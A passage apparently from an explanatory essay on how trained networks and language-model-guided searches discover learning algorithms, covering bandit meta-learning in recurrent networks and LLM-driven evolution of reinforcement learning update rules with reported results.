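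Training on reward can produce this kind of learner too. Suppose an agent faces two slot machines, one that pays out 80 per cent of the time and one that pays out 20 per cent. The better machine is chosen at random at the start of each episode, and the agent then plays many times. An agent that always picks the same machine wins half the time on average. To do better, it has to remember earlier results. Reward therefore favours weights that make the network learn during the episode.

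The reward also affects what kind of learning procedure the network acquires. A simple procedure, staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss, wins 68 per cent of the time in the long run. A better one keeps a running tally of the evidence. A win on one machine and a loss on the other are equally strong evidence for the first, and each multiplies the odds in its favour by four. An agent that always plays the machine with the better odds wins nearly 80 per cent of the time in a long episode. In a very short episode the two procedures do about equally well, so the reward barely favours the tally.

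Co-Reyes and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues (2016) and Wang and colleagues (2017), who trained recurrent networks in this way. A recurrent network has a memory because it carries some of its activations forward from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues later trained one on a task that scientists had given to monkeys, in which the better of two images changed from time to time. The network kept adapting to new rewards after the researchers froze its weights. Some of its units seemed to track the expected value of each choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did.

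Critics replied that the standard theory of learning from reward already predicts this. If a task contains hidden information, a good policy has to depend on past observations, and here those observations include rewards. Still, the behaviour shows that a search can find a learning procedure when nobody has written one into the candidates, though it doesn't show whether a network uses a crude rule or something close to Bayesian inference. Byrnes's point about slow runs is weaker here, because each episode is short and training can include a huge number of them.

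### Letting language models propose the candidates

Random changes to a complicated program usually break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that are likely to work, so it provides a prior over programs, or good coverage of them. Goldie and colleagues report that searches with language models typically test tens of algorithms, while evolution with random changes tests thousands. The search that found Lion, a method for updating a network's weights, tested 30,000 candidates in one run, even though it started from human-designed methods. In Goldie and colleagues' own comparison, a language model found effective algorithms with few tests, provided it started from a good one.

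In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used language models to write complete update rules as code. They kept the policy network, the optimiser and the training loop fixed. To encourage unfamiliar ideas, they banned several standard mechanisms, including temporal-difference learning. The language model either rewrote one major part of an existing rule or combined two rules. For combinations, the search favoured pairs of rules that scored well but differed from each other.

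Testing took a lot of computation. The researchers trained each candidate 25 times, with five runs on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so a search of ten generations took about 12 days. Each separate population received only 24 new candidates per generation, or 240 in total.

The language model made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from two runs with GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, while those from two runs with Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 0.37 and 0.47. The search space and the tests were the same, so the gap probably reflects the quality of the models' proposals, although two runs per model is a small sample.

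Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the two best rules and compared them with four standard algorithms on ten tasks, five of which the search hadn't used. At least one of the new rules had the highest average score on three tasks, and both tied for the best on two. On the other five, a standard algorithm did better. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming task that the search hadn't used, the better of the new rules scored 248 and the best standard algorithm scored 95. On Walker2d, a walking task, the better new rule scored 1,604 and the best standard algorithm scored 4,595. These scores come from the best point in each training run, and the new rules often failed to hold that level until the end.

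Both rules learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, then use those predictions to plan a few steps ahead. One trains the policy to copy the plans, while the other adjusts the policy directly to improve the predicted results. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new ones, and they attribute this to both the search space and the language model. When some familiar ideas were banned, the language model turned to other familiar ones.

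Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise code, may have gone further. It searched for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, an online summary of the work, it found mechanisms that people would not readily have thought of and that outperformed the best existing algorithms. One was a new version of a standard method that learns by reducing regret over past choices.
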